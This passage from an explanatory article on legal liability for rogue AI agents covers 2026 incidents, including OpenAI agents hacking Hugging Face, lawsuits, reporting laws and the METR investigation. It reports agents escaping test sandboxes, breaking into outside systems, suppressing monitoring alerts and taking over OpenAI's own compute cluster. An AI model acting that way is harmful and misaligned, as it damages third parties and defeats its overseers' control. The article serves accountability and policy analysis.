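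If staff learn during a run that an agent is inside a stranger's system and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the access from then on. US courts can also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. OpenAI's staff knew before July that agents were getting online, but that is not the same as knowing that the agents were breaking into another company.

Anthropic's position is different because its prompts ordered an attack, although the company believed the agent could reach only practice machines. An operator who orders a break-in, names the target vaguely and never checks the network would probably find it harder to deny intent than one whose coding agent broke in without being told to.

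*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats liability under the CFAA as an open question for both companies. The statute is easier to apply when an operator deliberately sends an agent somewhere. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon.

### Two lawsuits in California

A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), relies on California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system or causes such access. The word "causes" fits an operator who starts an agent,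 but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control.

LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. It prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" extends the section to ordinary deployers. LASST must still prove the rest of its claim. The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff, which could be a problem for LASST because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

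California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance (interfering with rights that a community shares). These claims largely avoid the question of whether OpenAI intended to hack anyone. The complaint calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its sandboxes and monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI's finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

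The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but orders to change how OpenAI tests models may still cost the company more.

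Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI may have told the victims of the others privately, and some incidents may have affected only OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations. California says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

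OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point, but they don't disprove the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. Small companies could face the same kind of claim, so any that advertise constant monitoring of their agents should make sure they are doing it.

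### Negligence, contracts and personal data

Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil suits over rogue agents would most likely depend on negligence. The victim would have to show that the operator failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and this becomes easier as incidents accumulate. After the 2026 cases, an operator who gives an agent an account-wide token and an open connection will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Proving a recoverable loss may be harder, because courts in both countries often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. An operator's best evidence of care is a dated record of the checks it made before each deployment.

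When another firm builds or runs a test, the contract should settle who checks the network, who watches the agents, who keeps the logs and who pays for damage. A misunderstanding about who was checking the network gave Anthropic's models access to the internet. The company is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that describes how it runs reviews and is not an admission of liability. The contract can divide the cost between the operator and the testing firm, but it can't stop an outsider from suing both.

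Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies also check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require those vendors to notify them of incidents that begin in the vendor's environment and reach their own. A clause requiring notice within 24 hours would be more useful than a promise to cooperate.

Data-breach laws apply if an agent exposes personal information. In the EU and the UK, the organisation responsible for the data must generally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Every US state has its own breach law, with different triggers and deadlines.

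These duties fall mainly on the organisation that held the data, which can't meet them until it knows about the breach. The operator may have separate duties for the copies its agent made. If the agent exposes the operator's own customer records, the operator has to give the notices itself.

### Incident reporting and whom it binds

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened outside "structured testing". The bill cites the July attack as an example of the danger, but that attack began in a structured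 test, so a developer might not have to report a repeat of it.

California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents to the state. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on the deception provision.

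The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code adds a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, but it was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how far the exemption would cover the July attack.

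All three sets of rules exclude some testing, although most of the serious cases known in 2026 happened during tests. The rules place their duties on model developers, so the laws that apply to a company that only uses an agent are mainly older and more general.

| Rule | Who it binds | When it matters to a small company using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA and Computer Misuse Act | Everyone | Somebody intended the unauthorised access, or perhaps knowingly let it continue |
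| Section 1714.46 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | A victim sues in California and the company blames the agent |
| California's unfair competition law | Businesses | The company misled people about its safeguards |
| Negligence | Everyone | The company skipped reasonable precautions and somebody suffered a loss |
| Data-breach laws | Organisations that hold personal data | The agent exposed customer or staff records |
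| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Only if it trains such a model |
| EU reporting on general-purpose models | Makers of the most powerful models | Only if it becomes the maker of such a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Large developers | Not at all |

The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Once those rules apply, a company that uses AI in these ways will have to tell the system's provider about serious incidents.

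### Six days at OpenAI

Reports to regulators usually rely on the operator's own investigation, but OpenAI also let in outsiders. Wijk and colleagues from METR spent two days at OpenAI from 29 July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions that the investigation could cover. The earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, and the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let the report quote at most 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on drafts, which led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

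Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack and had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR needs companies' goodwill for future access.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in the report itself that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The report contradicted OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that OpenAI's right to redact did not determine the findings. The investigation's narrow scope was probably the greater weakness, because it kept the investigators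 from asking how training had produced the behaviour.

METR had asked for much more in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a narrower investigation to establish the basic facts first, and a full one to take weeks or months.

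By that standard, the six days provided many transcripts and answers from staff, but not the main model or its training data. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was sensible containment, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same again. A developer that uses someone else's model should save the harness and instructions and record the exact model version, so that an investigator can repeat the run in a closed environment.

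### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

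Evaluators who are already inside a company can start work as soon as an incident begins, and they may notice one that the company has missed. Their access is less secure than that of bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter that a bank can't withdraw, because METR and the others work under agreements with the companies they examine. Most small companies couldn't host evaluators permanently, but they can choose an outside investigator in advance and agree in writing on what that person may see and publish.
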